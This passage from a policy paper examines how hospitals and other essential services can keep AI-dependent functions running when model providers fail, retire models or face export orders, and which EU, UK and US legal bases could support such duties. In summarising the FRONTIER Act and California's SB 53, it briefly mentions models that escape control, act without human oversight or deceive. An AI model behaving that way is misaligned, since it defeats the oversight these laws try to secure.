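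The Act also limits what customers can take with them. Exportable data includes the customer's inputs and outputs, but not the provider's trade secrets or protected intellectual property. Providers of basic infrastructure, such as rented servers, must help customers achieve "functional equivalence", meaning a comparable result from the new service. Software providers need only offer open interfaces and export the data in a usable format. A model API most likely falls into the software group, and Gauci concludes that the Act gives customers no way to obtain the model's weights.

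The EU may soon loosen the rules for older contracts. According to Greenberg Traurig, the Council's draft would exempt smaller providers of non-infrastructure services from most switching duties under contracts signed by 12 September 2025. The same exemption would cover any provider that had adapted most of such a service to one customer. The ban on switching charges would still apply, and the draft would expressly allow proportionate penalties for early termination. The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks could not begin until the Parliament had agreed its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

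### What DORA adds for banks

Article 28(8) of DORA requires a financial firm to have an exit strategy for every technology service that supports a critical or important function. The strategy must allow for the supplier failing or its service deteriorating. The firm must identify alternatives, plan how to move the service and its data, and test and review the plan.

A useful test of an exit plan would involve trying the replacement, not just reviewing the plan in a meeting. A bank that uses a hosted model to detect fraud could send a day's payments to the replacement as well, compare the alerts, and time how long its engineers take to switch. If the bank can tolerate four hours without fraud checks and the switch takes nine, it needs a backup already running.

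Article 30 of DORA also requires the contract to commit the supplier to an adequate transition period for critical functions, and to returning the bank's data in an accessible format if the supplier becomes insolvent. An insolvent supplier may be unable to do this, though. If nobody is paying its engineers, the bank may get a claim for damages instead of its data. Banks should therefore keep their own current copies of anything they couldn't work without. Hospitals and water companies would benefit from the same preparation, but DORA does not apply to them.

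### Three insolvencies

UKCloud was a British company that hosted systems for the NHS, police forces and government departments. On 25 October 2022 a court ordered its liquidation and appointed the official receiver, a government officer, to run it. The Cabinet Office agreed to cover his costs and any claims against him. A minister told Parliament that a normal liquidation could not have protected public services in this way, according to Parallel Parliament's *Notification of Contingent Liabilities* (2022).

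In *Cabinet Office warned of ‘serious risk’ to services*, Trendall (2022) reported that the government expected to fund the service for only about six weeks. One NHS software supplier had calculated before the collapse that it would need three months to move. In November the liquidators raised prices roughly sevenfold, backdated to the start of the month, because the law did not let them trade at a loss. A customer that had been paying £50,000 a month now owed more than £350,000, and customers that refused the increase had no guarantee of continued service.

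The cloud services had closed and every customer had moved by 22 February 2023, according to the official notice *Virtual Infrastructure Group Limited and UKCloud Limited*. Quin (2023), in *Contingent Liabilities*, told Parliament that there had been "no unexpected disruptions to public services". This does not rule out disruption the government had expected, but no large failure came to light. By May 2024, the Cabinet Office had paid £20 million and recovered £2.5 million, and the liquidation was still unfinished, according to Trendall (2024), in *Cabinet Office counts cost of UKCloud collapse*.

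Cyxtera, an American company with more than 60 data centres and 2,300 customers, relied on private money when it entered Chapter 11 on 4 June 2023. Chapter 11 lets a company keep trading while a court supervises the restructuring of its debts. Some of Cyxtera's lenders offered $200 million to keep it going. Cyxtera (2023) announced that the court had released up to $54 million of this immediately, and that it could pay its staff and suppliers and run its sites without interruption.

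Data Center Frontier's *Colocation Provider Cyxtera Files for Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2023) explains that the lenders had the right to take a controlling stake, so by paying they were protecting a business they might soon own. But Cyxtera's survival did not keep every site open. The company planned to leave an unused site in Washington state and another at Halfweg in the Netherlands, according to the trade publication DCD. When it agreed its sale to the investment firm Brookfield, it also secured the option to leave six sites in 2024. Any customer in a closing site would have had to move its equipment, even if the company was healthy by then.

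Viola Credit led a $50 million loan in 2024 to Builder.ai, a British start-up that built apps for other businesses. In May 2025 it seized $37 million from the company's accounts, leaving $5 million, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized* (2025). The lenders had reason to be alarmed, since Builder.ai had forecast sales of $220 million but made about $50 million, according to Bloomberg's *Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025).

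Little has been published about what happened to the customers. The National (2025) quoted a LinkedIn user who asked how they would get the code for finished apps they had paid for. BusinessCloud (2025) reported that two months after the company filed for bankruptcy in the United States, it still had no administrators in Britain, and about 200 former employees could not claim redundancy pay from the state. British customers who wanted their code would also have had difficulty finding someone in charge.

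None of the three companies sold access to a leading AI model. Customers of UKCloud and Cyxtera could move to another company's servers and get much the same service, but a customer of a failed model provider might find that nobody else was allowed to run the model.

### How lenders get a say

Customers of AI services may depend on lenders they have never heard of, because technology companies often do not own the data centres they use. A separate company, called a special-purpose vehicle, borrows money to build the data centre and repays the debt with the technology company's rent. This keeps much of the borrowing off the technology company's balance sheet.

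The Internet Policy Review article describes a large example in Louisiana, where Beignet Investor LLC issued $27.3 billion of debt, maturing in 2049, to build a campus for Meta. Under certain conditions, Meta must make a capped payment if the leases end and the property has lost too much value. These terms cover how investors are repaid and do not settle whether a service running at the site could continue or move.

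The same article reports a Bank of England warning that data centres which cannot support newer AI chips may become outdated sooner than expected. If the tenants leave before the debt is repaid, the lenders have to find new ones. NYU DRI's *The AI Race Beyond Chips* also describes this risk. Loan agreements commonly give lenders rights over the building, the equipment and the rent. After a default, lenders may be able to replace the operator, sell the site or refuse further funding.

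Lenders usually earn more from a working data centre than from an empty one, so they will often want it to stay open. But they have no reason to prefer a hospital's transcription service to a new tenant who pays twice as much. The hospital is not a party to the loan and may not learn of the default until the service stops.

### The continuity-funding gap

Koon Ghee Wee calls this kind of shortage a "continuity-funding gap". It is the cost of maintaining a service, transferring it or shutting it down safely, minus the money that is both legally available and on hand soon enough. That excludes money in a failed company's account if a lender has first claim on it, and a government loan that arrives too late for a hospital relying on the service.

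Suppose a company that supplies speech-to-text software to 400 hospitals becomes insolvent. Its service costs £1.5 million a month to run, and each hospital pays £2,250 a month, or £900,000 in total. The company has £4 million in the bank, but a lender controls £3.4 million of it, which leaves £600,000. The hospitals need four months to move, and 100 of them leave at the end of each month. The running costs stay the same because the remaining hospitals still need the whole system.

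| Month | Hospitals paying | Running cost | Fees received | Funds left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | £1,500,000 | £900,000 | £0 |
| 2 | 300 | £1,500,000 | £675,000 | −£825,000 |
| 3 | 200 | £1,500,000 | £450,000 | −£1,875,000 |
| 4 | 100 | £1,500,000 | £225,000 | −£3,150,000 |

The company runs out of money after one month, when 300 hospitals are still using the service, and its shortfall over the four months is £3.15 million. If the lender released its £3.4 million, the company could pay for all four months and have £250,000 left. The lender therefore decides whether the hospitals keep their service, unless somebody else pays.

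The liquidator could instead raise prices. In the fourth month, the last 100 hospitals would each have to pay £15,000, nearly seven times the normal fee, to cover the running costs. UKCloud's customers faced an increase of about that size. Higher prices also encourage hospitals to leave sooner, which raises the bill for those that can't.

### Escrow of model weights

Under an escrow agreement, a software company deposits its code with a third party, which releases it to customers if the company fails. A model provider could deposit its weights in the same way, along with the software and instructions needed to run them. Escrow is the only usual remedy that could preserve the model's behavior after its provider shuts down.

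Each extra copy of the weights increases the risk of theft. Someone who steals a copy can remove the model's safeguards and use it without supervision, and the provider cannot switch it off. For a model such as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners, that risk probably outweighs the benefit to any hospital. Encrypting the copy and splitting the key between two custodians would help, but to run the model, somebody would still have to decrypt the weights in a hurry on less familiar machines.

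Escrow is also less useful for the largest models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and needs a cluster of specialised chips to run. A customer that received the model would still have to find such a cluster and engineers who could operate it.

Both objections are much weaker for small, specialised models. Theft of a speech-to-text model would hurt its maker's business, but the model could not help anyone build a weapon. A hospital group could also run such a model on a few servers. A legal duty could therefore require escrow for models of this kind when essential services depend on them, and rely on other remedies for the most capable models. The escrow agreement should also bind the provider's lenders, who may otherwise claim the weights as security.

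### Funded wind-down plans

A wind-down plan explains how a company would close without harming its customers, including which staff would stay, which services would keep running and for how long. The FCA already expects many financial firms to have one. For an AI provider, the plan would need funding that lenders cannot seize, such as a trust fund or a bank guarantee.

The speech-to-text company would need £3.15 million. To save that over three years, it would have to put aside £87,500 a month, or about £219 per hospital, which would add nearly 10% to the hospitals' fees. That is a lot for a public hospital, though cheaper than paying seven times the normal price in an emergency.

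The cost would fall hardest on small providers. A start-up may have little spare cash, while a large cloud company can offer a guarantee from its parent. A strict rule could therefore drive customers towards the few suppliers they already depend on too much. The law could reduce this problem by requiring providers to set aside funds only for serving essential users. If the speech-to-text company also served 5,000 podcasters, it would not need to set aside money to keep transcribing their episodes.

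### Special administration

In an ordinary insolvency, the people in charge work mainly for the creditors, but for some utilities British law requires them to put continued supply first. When the energy supplier Bulb failed in November 2021, a court put it into special administration, in which the administrators had to keep its roughly 1.5 million customers supplied at the lowest reasonable cost. The government lent them the money to buy energy until a rival, Octopus, took over the customers in December 2022.

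UKCloud's liquidation had a similar result, but only because the Cabinet Office chose to pay. UK Government Investments, a state-owned advisory body, has since helped several departments plan for the failure of critical suppliers, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26*. A special regime would replace these improvised rescues with a known procedure and make clear to lenders in advance that continuity comes first.

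A special regime would work well for a British cloud company but much less well for an American model developer, because British courts have no practical power over machines in the United States. Replacing a developer would also be harder than replacing an energy supplier. When Bulb failed, Octopus could supply its customers with identical electricity, but a rival could not supply an insolvent developer's model without the model's weights. If lenders expected the government to cover running costs in a crisis, they would have less reason to check whether a provider could cover them itself. The regime should therefore let the government recover what it lends before ordinary creditors are paid.

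### Notice before a model is retired

Solvent companies also withdraw models, usually to free their chips for newer ones. The leading developers differ in how much warning they give, and they set their policies themselves:

- **Anthropic** promised at least 60 days' notice in the policy it was publishing in 2025. That November it also undertook to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.
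- **OpenAI** publishes a shutdown date for each model. It gave API customers three months' notice for GPT-4.5 in April 2025, but only three days for its older Codex models in March 2023. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, then restored it for paying users after complaints.
- **Google** lists retirement dates in advance on its cloud platform. It retired the last version of Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2025, a year after releasing it.

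A customer should check the current policy before relying on it, and ask for the notice period to be written into its contract. Users of one Grok version reportedly received two weeks' notice, which would not be enough for the hospital in the earlier example. Even 60 days would leave the hospital only three and a half weeks to choose a replacement and adapt its prompts before five weeks of testing. Anthropic's promise to preserve weights is valuable, but the company can preserve a model without offering it to customers, and the promise lasts only as long as the company does.

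A statutory minimum would cost the least of the four remedies. Six months would be a reasonable starting point for essential services, since the NHS supplier needed three months just to move between hosting companies, and that move didn't change how its software behaved. The rule should apply whatever the provider calls the model, so that providers can't avoid it by labelling everything a "preview".

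Developers would object that old models take up scarce chips and may have security flaws that newer ones don't. The first objection is mainly about cost, and a provider could meet it by keeping the old model available only to registered essential users, at a price that covered the machines. The second requires an exception, because a provider that discovers a dangerous flaw or receives a government order must be able to withdraw the model at once. The customer would then have to rely on whatever fallback it can start within four hours.

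## Choosing a legal basis for a new continuity duty

To require providers to give six months' notice before retiring a model, a lawmaker needs a legal basis, meaning the treaty article or statute that gives the power to impose the rule. The basis limits what the rule can contain. For example, the EU's emergency powers support temporary measures but not a permanent notice period. The basis also affects who can enforce the rule, because EU agencies may exercise only narrowly defined powers.

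The Court of Justice can annul an entire EU law if it was adopted on the wrong legal basis. Governments and EU institutions have about two months after publication to request annulment. Companies can rarely sue directly, but they can challenge the law years later in a national court, which must refer the question to the Court of Justice if it thinks the law is invalid. A model provider fined in 2031 could therefore still have the continuity duty declared invalid.

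### What Article 114 allows

The AI Act, DORA, NIS2 and the Data Act rest on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, although the AI Act also uses the treaty's data protection article for some of its rules on biometrics. Article 114 lets the European Parliament and the Council harmonise national laws through measures "which have as their object the establishment and functioning of the internal market" (quoted in Council of the European Union, 2023). No single government can veto such a measure. Because its object must be the internal market, a continuity duty meant to protect patients or prevent power cuts must also address trade between member states.

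The Court set the limits of harmonisation in *Tobacco Advertising* (2000), the first case in which it annulled a harmonisation law, according to *The limits of legislative Harmonization Ten Years after Tobacco Advertising* (2011). The directive banned almost all tobacco advertising, with the stated aim of opening up the market for the products that carry advertisements. The Court accepted that argument for newspapers and magazines, which cross borders, but not for hotel ashtrays and parasols, because it did not see how banning advertisements on them would help trade in those products.

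Under the resulting test, national laws must differ, or be likely to differ, in ways that obstruct trade or appreciably distort competition. An abstract risk of this is not enough. The EU measure must also genuinely help to remove or prevent the problem. If it does, the legislature's decisive reason for acting may be another aim, such as public health.

*Vodafone* (2010) made the test easier to pass. Mobile phone companies challenged EU caps on roaming charges, arguing that the caps controlled prices and did not harmonise anything. The Court upheld the caps. The average retail price of a roaming call was more than five times the wholesale cost, and governments were under pressure to respond. The Court thought they were likely to respond in different ways, so the EU could act before they passed conflicting laws.

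Legislators have learned to write recitals that fit these judgments. For example, *The Good, the Bad, or the Ugly* explains that the EU's crypto-assets regulation justifies its use of Article 114 by citing a creeping fragmentation of national rules. In *Licence to Regulate*, Engel (2025) argues that Article 114 has become the default basis for digital laws, partly because it is convenient, and that the choice is open to dispute.

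### Applying the test to model providers

Few if any national continuity laws are written specifically for AI models, so a new EU duty would depend heavily on *Vodafone*, which allows the EU to act before differing national laws exist if it has evidence that they are likely. Suppose France required providers to restore a model within four hours, Italy required a second data centre on Italian soil, and Poland required six months' notice before retirement. A provider serving all three countries from the same machines would have to meet every rule or leave a market.

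The Commission should therefore collect national bills, ministers' statements and regulators' plans. A long list of outages would help show that the duty was worth its cost, but not that national laws were obstructing trade. Some evidence should be available, since NIS2 already lets member states set stricter cybersecurity rules than its own, and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave governments a reason to do so.

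The text should also stop member states from adding their own restoration times for the same services. If France could still require four hours after the EU had chosen eight, the obstacle would remain. The tobacco directive was defective partly because it did not guarantee free movement for complying products.

A duty on model providers is easier to defend under Article 114 than a duty on hospitals. Providers sell the same service across the EU, whereas a rule about how nurses work on paper during an outage has little to do with trade. Article 168 of the treaty also requires the EU to respect member states' responsibility for organising health care. NIS2 regulates the security of hospitals' systems under Article 114, but a detailed EU rule on ward staffing during outages would be much more open to legal challenge.

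Article 114 does not cover taxes, so funding also needs care. The EU could probably require each provider to set aside its own money for an orderly wind-down, but a levy paid into a common EU fund would be legally riskier. When the EU created a fund for failing banks in 2014, member states signed a separate treaty to transfer the banks' contributions into it, partly because of doubts about Article 114.

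A duty on providers to plan for recovery, give notice and help customers leave would probably survive a legal challenge if it had good evidence behind it and included a clause barring additional national rules.

### Who could enforce the duty

In 2012 the EU gave ESMA, its securities markets authority, the power to ban short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall. The United Kingdom, then a member state, challenged the power. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Council & Parliament* (2013), the Court's adviser agreed that the power went too far for a harmonising measure. He thought it needed Article 352, which requires unanimity, so the UK could have vetoed it.

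The Court disagreed and upheld the power. According to Brick Court Chambers' *Short selling regulation upheld* (2014), the Court had to stress how narrowly the law confined ESMA. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* (2014) explains that the agency could act only on a threat to the orderly functioning of financial markets or to the stability of the financial system. ESMA also had to show that national authorities had not dealt with the threat adequately, consult other bodies and review its measure regularly.

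An EU agency with the power to order a provider to keep a model running would need similar limits. The law might allow an order only if losing the model would endanger life or stop an essential service in at least two member states, and only for 30 days at a time. A general power to require "appropriate continuity measures" would be much easier to challenge.

Giving the power to the AI Office would avoid part of this problem, because the office is part of the Commission and the Court's limits on delegation to agencies do not apply to it in the same way. But Schrepel and de Boiscuillé (2026), in *Questioning the Digital Markets Act's Legality*, question whether the EU's law on the largest online platforms is valid under Article 114, given how the Commission enforces it. Their argument is a reason to put the main requirements in the law itself and leave the Commission less to decide company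 by company.

### Emergency measures under Article 122

Article 122 lets the Council adopt measures suited to the economic situation, particularly when severe difficulties arise in the supply of certain products. The Commission proposes the measure and the Council votes by qualified majority. Parliament has no vote, so the procedure can be very fast.

Verfassungsblog (2025) describes a growing reliance on such powers since the pandemic and the energy crisis. The EU used Article 122 again in 2025 for SAFE, a defence loan programme unrelated to the American SAFE AI bill. Parliament's legal affairs committee considered Article 122 the wrong basis, according to the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)*. Parliament sued but asked the Court to keep the loans in effect in the meantime. The Commission insists that Article 122 is the "sole and appropriate legal basis", Eunews reports.

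Chieze, in *The European Parliament’s Challenge to SAFE*, expects the Court to uphold the SAFE programme. She says using Article 122 requires urgency, exceptionality, temporariness and solidarity between member states. Anyone planning to rely on Article 122 should check whether the Court has ruled in the case (C-560/25).

Even a generous judgment would not make Article 122 suitable for a standing duty, because hospitals need notice periods and tested fallbacks even when nothing is urgent. The article would fit a sudden loss better. If a foreign order removed a model that hundreds of hospitals used, the Council might require other providers to give those hospitals priority for three months, though the hospitals would still need time to test the replacement.

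### The telecoms precedent

The European Electronic Communications Code, a 2018 directive, shows that Article 114 can support a duty of availability. Its Article 108 requires member states to ensure the "fullest possible availability" of voice and internet services during a catastrophic network breakdown or force majeure. The rule is stricter for calls to the emergency services, where voice providers must take all necessary measures to ensure uninterrupted access.

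This structure would suit AI well because a continuity law could set a demanding standard for a few functions, such as sorting emergency calls, and require reasonable efforts elsewhere. Providers would then not have to pay to protect every chatbot user to the standard needed when lives are at risk.

The comparison has weaknesses. Phone networks use common standards, so a mobile phone that loses its network can often make an emergency call over a competitor's, but a hospital's prompts might produce unsafe answers on a competitor's model. Telecoms operators also work under national authorisation and have equipment in the country, whereas a model provider may have neither. No judgment has tested Article 108 of the Code against the limits of Article 114, so the Code is a useful example of what legislators thought they could do, but it doesn't prove that they were right.

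### Security, cost and the freedom to run a business

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, so an EU duty could not cover which models a country's intelligence service keeps available. But governments cannot avoid EU law just by citing security. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court applied EU law to phone companies that had to retain data for security purposes. A duty on providers that serve hospitals should be compatible with Article 4(2) if it excludes services used only for defence or intelligence.

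Any EU duty must also be proportionate. The Court usually leaves that judgment to legislators unless the measure is manifestly inappropriate, but they should still compare the costs of the options. Suppose a model costs €10 million a month to run, and hospitals and utilities account for 3% of its use. A complete standby copy would add €10 million a month, while standby capacity for only those essential users would add about €300,000 if costs rise in line with use. The legislature would need a strong reason to require the complete copy.

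The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business, and two cases give an idea of how much a law can ask:

- In *Scarlet Extended* (2011), the Court rejected an order that would have made an internet provider filter all its customers' traffic indefinitely, at its own expense.
- In *Sky Österreich* (2013), it upheld a rule that broadcasters with exclusive rights must let rivals show short news extracts for no more than the cost of providing access.

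A duty to keep an old model running for six months, for registered essential users who pay for the machines, is closer to the duty upheld in *Sky Österreich*. A duty to run it free for as long as any hospital wants it would have the same faults as the order in *Scarlet Extended*. Compulsory escrow of model weights would also interfere with the provider's property and trade secrets, which is another reason to limit escrow to small, specialised models.

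### What the Commission could do without a new law

The Commission can amend parts of the AI Act through delegated acts, which take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. This is much quicker than new legislation. But a delegated act cannot change a law's essential elements, and the Court held in *Parliament v Council* (2012) that these include provisions requiring political choices. A continuity duty requires such choices because it must settle who keeps a service running and at whose expense.

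**Article 7** lets the Commission add uses to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. A new use must fall within an area already on the list and pose at least as much risk as the systems already there. The Commission could add AI that balances an electricity grid, which would end the argument over whether such AI is a safety component. It would then have to depart from its own draft guidelines, which exclude most tools that optimise a grid. It could not easily add hospital transcription, because the health-related uses in Annex III concern access to care and emergency triage, not record-keeping. Adding a use also would not change the duties that apply to high-risk systems, which do not require the AI itself to stay available.

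**Article 51** lets the Commission change the compute threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk, so that it keeps up with the state of the art. Lowering the threshold tenfold, to 10<sup>24</sup> operations, would bring in older and cheaper models, some of which hospitals may well use. But a threshold chosen to measure dependence, rather than to track technical progress, would invite a legal challenge. Lowering it would also achieve little, since the providers it brought in would probably have no duty to prevent outages.

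Article 52 is more promising, because it lets the Commission specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII for designating models. The Commission could tell officials to count the hospitals that use a model through a software company's single API account, which would correct the undercount that Röttger and colleagues identified. Adding substitutability as a criterion would be bolder, and providers could argue that the Commission had created a new test rather than updated an existing one. Even then, the provider of a designated model would have to manage only risks that meet the definition in Article 3(65), and only Parliament and the Council can rewrite that definition to include outages.

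Article 21(5) of NIS2 gives the Commission its most useful existing power over continuity. The Commission used it to write the detailed rules for clouds and data centres, and could amend them so that a company's recovery objectives must reflect how long an outage its known essential customers can tolerate. It could also write technical rules on how hospitals and utilities test their fallbacks. A single four-hour limit for every cloud service would probably go too far, because NIS2 requires measures proportionate to each company's own risks. New legislation would be needed to create a right to notice before a healthy company retires a product, or to provide money when a provider fails, because these powers cannot do either.

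### Regulations or a new Act in the UK

British ministers can make regulations only if an Act of Parliament gives them the power. They made the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 under a power to implement EU law, but that power ended with Brexit. A later Act let ministers replace inherited EU rules, but not in ways that increased the overall regulatory burden, and that power expired in June 2026. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers make new regulations, but until it becomes law they have no general way to impose a continuity duty on model providers.

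In finance, ministers already have the power they need, because the Treasury can designate a model provider as a critical third party. Any benefit to a water company that depends on the same model would be incidental.

Regulations are quicker to change than an Act, which is useful for details such as reporting thresholds. However, British courts can overturn regulations but not an Act. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court ruled against a residence test for legal aid because the minister had tried to introduce it by an order that the parent Act did not authorise. Duties that take money or rights from someone else, such as escrow, protected funds or special administration, therefore belong in an Act. Parliament used an Act to create the special administration regime that was applied to the energy supplier Bulb.

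In a sudden crisis, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows the government to make emergency regulations, including ones that requisition property. These lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and last at most 30 days. Like Article 122, this power might protect supply for a few weeks but cannot create a lasting duty. It also has little practical effect on data centres in other countries.

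### Existing powers in the United States

Export control law lets the US Commerce Department forbid a company from supplying a product abroad without a licence. The department used this power in June 2026 against two of Anthropic's models. It can grant a licence, but it cannot make the company sell anything or keep its servers running, so a British hospital could still lose its service even if its supplier had a licence.

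Procurement is more flexible. A federal agency can write recovery times, notice periods and help with switching providers into its own contracts, and if enough agencies did so, providers might offer the same terms to other customers. But a private hospital cannot enforce the government's contract. The government can also use procurement to remove a supplier, as it did when it barred agencies from buying Huawei equipment. An agency that relied on that supplier's product would then have to replace it.

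The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closer to ensuring supply. It lets the president make companies put certain contracts ahead of other work, and it defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. Congress must periodically renew its main powers, so anyone relying on them should check that they are in force. The president could use them to give a hospital priority for scarce computing capacity, but not to revive an insolvent provider.

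### The three federal bills and California's SB 53

Congress can regulate interstate and foreign commerce, so it has ample power to impose a continuity duty on companies that sell AI across state lines. The bills proposed in 2026 would use that power mainly to stop dangerous models.

Six House members introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The model must also have helped with a weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or serious crime, or escaped control. A model outage that led to the deaths of 60 patients would meet none of these conditions.

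The bill's emergency powers could themselves interrupt a service. The commerce secretary could provisionally suspend a model for up to 45 days, then suspend it by final order for 90 days at a time. A provisional order and one final order could together suspend a model for 135 days. The provider could ask for a hearing, but the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill lists no right for customers to be heard.

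Some provisions would still help them. The secretary could limit a restriction to particular people or uses, leaving hospitals connected. The section would also be the federal government's only way to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, which should make it harder to use export controls for the same purpose at a few hours' notice.

An order could also disable a fallback because, unless the secretary decided otherwise, it would cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained substantially on the model's outputs. If a hospital responded to the order by having the same provider train a replacement on 50,000 letters that the old model had written, the order might cover the replacement too. A hospital that used an unrelated supplier would have a better argument that the order did not bind it.

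*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, and mentions no continuity duty in any of them. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet government safety standards. Its emergency power to halt models would start almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) does not mention a continuity duty either, although Jacobs lists critical infrastructure among the things that unchecked AI threatens.

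MONITOR would be the easiest of the three to adapt because a licence can have conditions. Congress could make approval depend on a tested recovery plan and a promise to give notice before withdrawal. A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require the largest developers to be able to shut their systems down, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. The act would also preserve records of failures. If Congress gave customers access to these records, they could help customers learn why a service stopped.

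California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no continuity duty. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but those incidents involve stolen weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control or deception by a model, so an outage alone does not qualify. The law also provides for planning a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which might eventually give some researchers an alternative supplier.

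States could still go further. A state can regulate its hospitals and utilities, and set terms for its own purchases. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court upheld California's conditions on pork sold there, even though most of the farms were in other states. A similar condition on models sold to Californian hospitals would have a reasonable chance of surviving a legal challenge. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have blocked new state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but arguably not a continuity duty. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the current bills would override stronger state laws.

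### Matching duties to legal bases

| Duty | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a hosted model before essential users suffer serious harm | Stricter technical rules under NIS2; a fixed time limit needs a new Article 114 law | Regulations under the bill once it is law; existing powers for suppliers to finance | New federal or state law; contracts for the government's own use |
| Give notice before retiring a model | New Article 114 law | Regulations if the final bill allows them, otherwise a new Act | New federal or state law; contracts for the government's own use |
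| Keep a tested fallback in hospitals and utilities | Technical rules under NIS2; national law for staffing and care | Regulations under the bill once it is law | State law |
| Treat AI that balances a power grid as high-risk | Delegated act under Article 7 of the AI Act | New Act | New federal or state law |
| Treat outages as a systemic risk of general-purpose models | Amendment of the AI Act under Article 114 | New Act | New federal law |
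| Place small, widely used models in escrow | New Article 114 law | New Act | New federal or state law |
| Protect money for winding a service down | New Article 114 law, without a common levy | New Act | New federal law |
| Put essential users ahead of creditors in an insolvency | New Article 114 law or national insolvency law | New Act | New federal law, since bankruptcy is a federal matter |
| Give hospitals priority for a few weeks or months after a sudden loss | Article 122 | Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Defense Production Act, if its powers are in force |

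## Drafting a continuity duty and testing whether it works

A lawmaker with a sound legal basis still has to decide whom a continuity duty binds, when it applies, what it requires, how companies prove they comply, and what happens if they don't. The best design probably combines duties on the organisations that use AI with oversight of the few suppliers that many of them cannot quickly replace.

### Whom to bind

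| Body | What it can do about an outage | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre operator | Maintain power and cooling, test generators | Tell which customers' work is urgent |
| Cloud provider | Move work between sites, reserve capacity | Adapt a customer's application to run elsewhere |
| Model provider | Run the model in several clouds, give notice before retiring it | Judge how long each hospital can manage without it |
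| Deployer | Set its tolerable outage, keep another way of working | Repair the model, or see who else depends on it |

The deployer is the easiest party to regulate because it is in the country, already has a regulator, and is the only one that knows how an interruption would affect its patients or customers. But a duty on the deployer alone would make it responsible for faults it cannot see. The law should therefore require the deployer to keep its essential functions running and require suppliers to make that possible by disclosing their dependencies, joining tests and giving notice.

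Suppliers also need to know who their essential users are. A hospital could register with the company that sells it a letter-drafting tool. That company would have to pass the registration to the model provider, which would pass it to the cloud provider. The registration needs to include only the function and how long an outage it can tolerate. A fuller list showing which hospitals rely on which servers would help an attacker.

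### What triggers the duty

A continuity duty should be triggered by how much others depend on a service, although dependence is difficult to define. A trigger based on capability would miss old models that hospitals rely on, and one based on user numbers would catch services that nobody urgently needs. In the Commons committee debate of 5 February 2026, transcribed by Westminster Brief, the minister defended the power to designate critical suppliers by citing Synnovis, a pathology company whose systems attackers disabled in 2024, disrupting more than 11,000 hospital appointments and operations. The shadow minister replied that a hospital would also stop working without its cleaners, porters or taxis, so a test of impact would exclude almost no one.

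Chris Vince, a Labour MP, suggested that the difference might be how quickly the loss of a service matters. A workable test based on this idea compares the longest tolerable outage with the time the deployer needs to switch to a substitute.

| Use of AI | Tolerable outage | Time to switch | Exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting emergency calls, with a second system already running | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | No |
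| Drafting discharge letters, with no fallback | 4 hours | 5 weeks | Yes |
| Writing marketing copy | 3 days | 1 day | No |

A regulator could designate a supplier if its failure would leave more than a set number of essential services exposed. Deployers could report both times from their own tests, so the regulator would not have to find out which alternatives each hospital could use in practice. The shadow minister doubted that a regulator could ever do that. User numbers would still be a sensible first filter for deciding which suppliers to ask about.

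### Outcomes or measures

A duty can require an outcome, such as restoring service within the tolerable outage, or specific measures, such as keeping a backup. Inspectors can check measures more easily, but backups don't always work. The AWS outage of October 2025 began when two redundant components interfered with each other, and Google's backup generator controller in London had the same blind spot as the main one. A duty to achieve an outcome is harder to meet with equipment that doesn't work, and it lets a small hospital use typists where a large one pays for a second model. But nobody knows whether an organisation can achieve the outcome until something fails, so the law must also require tests.

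PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns to pause development of the most advanced AI, gave the Commons committee a draft clause of this kind. Operators of essential services would have to identify their essential functions and be able to run them in a "degraded mode" if an AI system became unavailable. They would also need to be able to disable the system, and would have to test both abilities periodically and report the results to their regulator. The clause applies whatever the cause, including a fault, a provider's insolvency or a foreign order.

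The proposal has some weaknesses. Essential functions would have to remain available throughout an interruption, which is stricter than necessary for work that can wait a few hours, such as drafting discharge letters. But the clause does not say how poor the degraded service may be, so an operator could arguably comply with a fallback that gave many wrong answers. It also covers only systems based on machine learning. The group's own main example, the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed about 8.5 million computers in July 2024, involved no AI. A revised clause might read:

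> An operator of an essential service must be able to keep each essential function within its tolerable outage if any digital service the function depends on becomes unavailable for any reason. A function has resumed only when its results meet the minimum quality that the operator recorded in advance.

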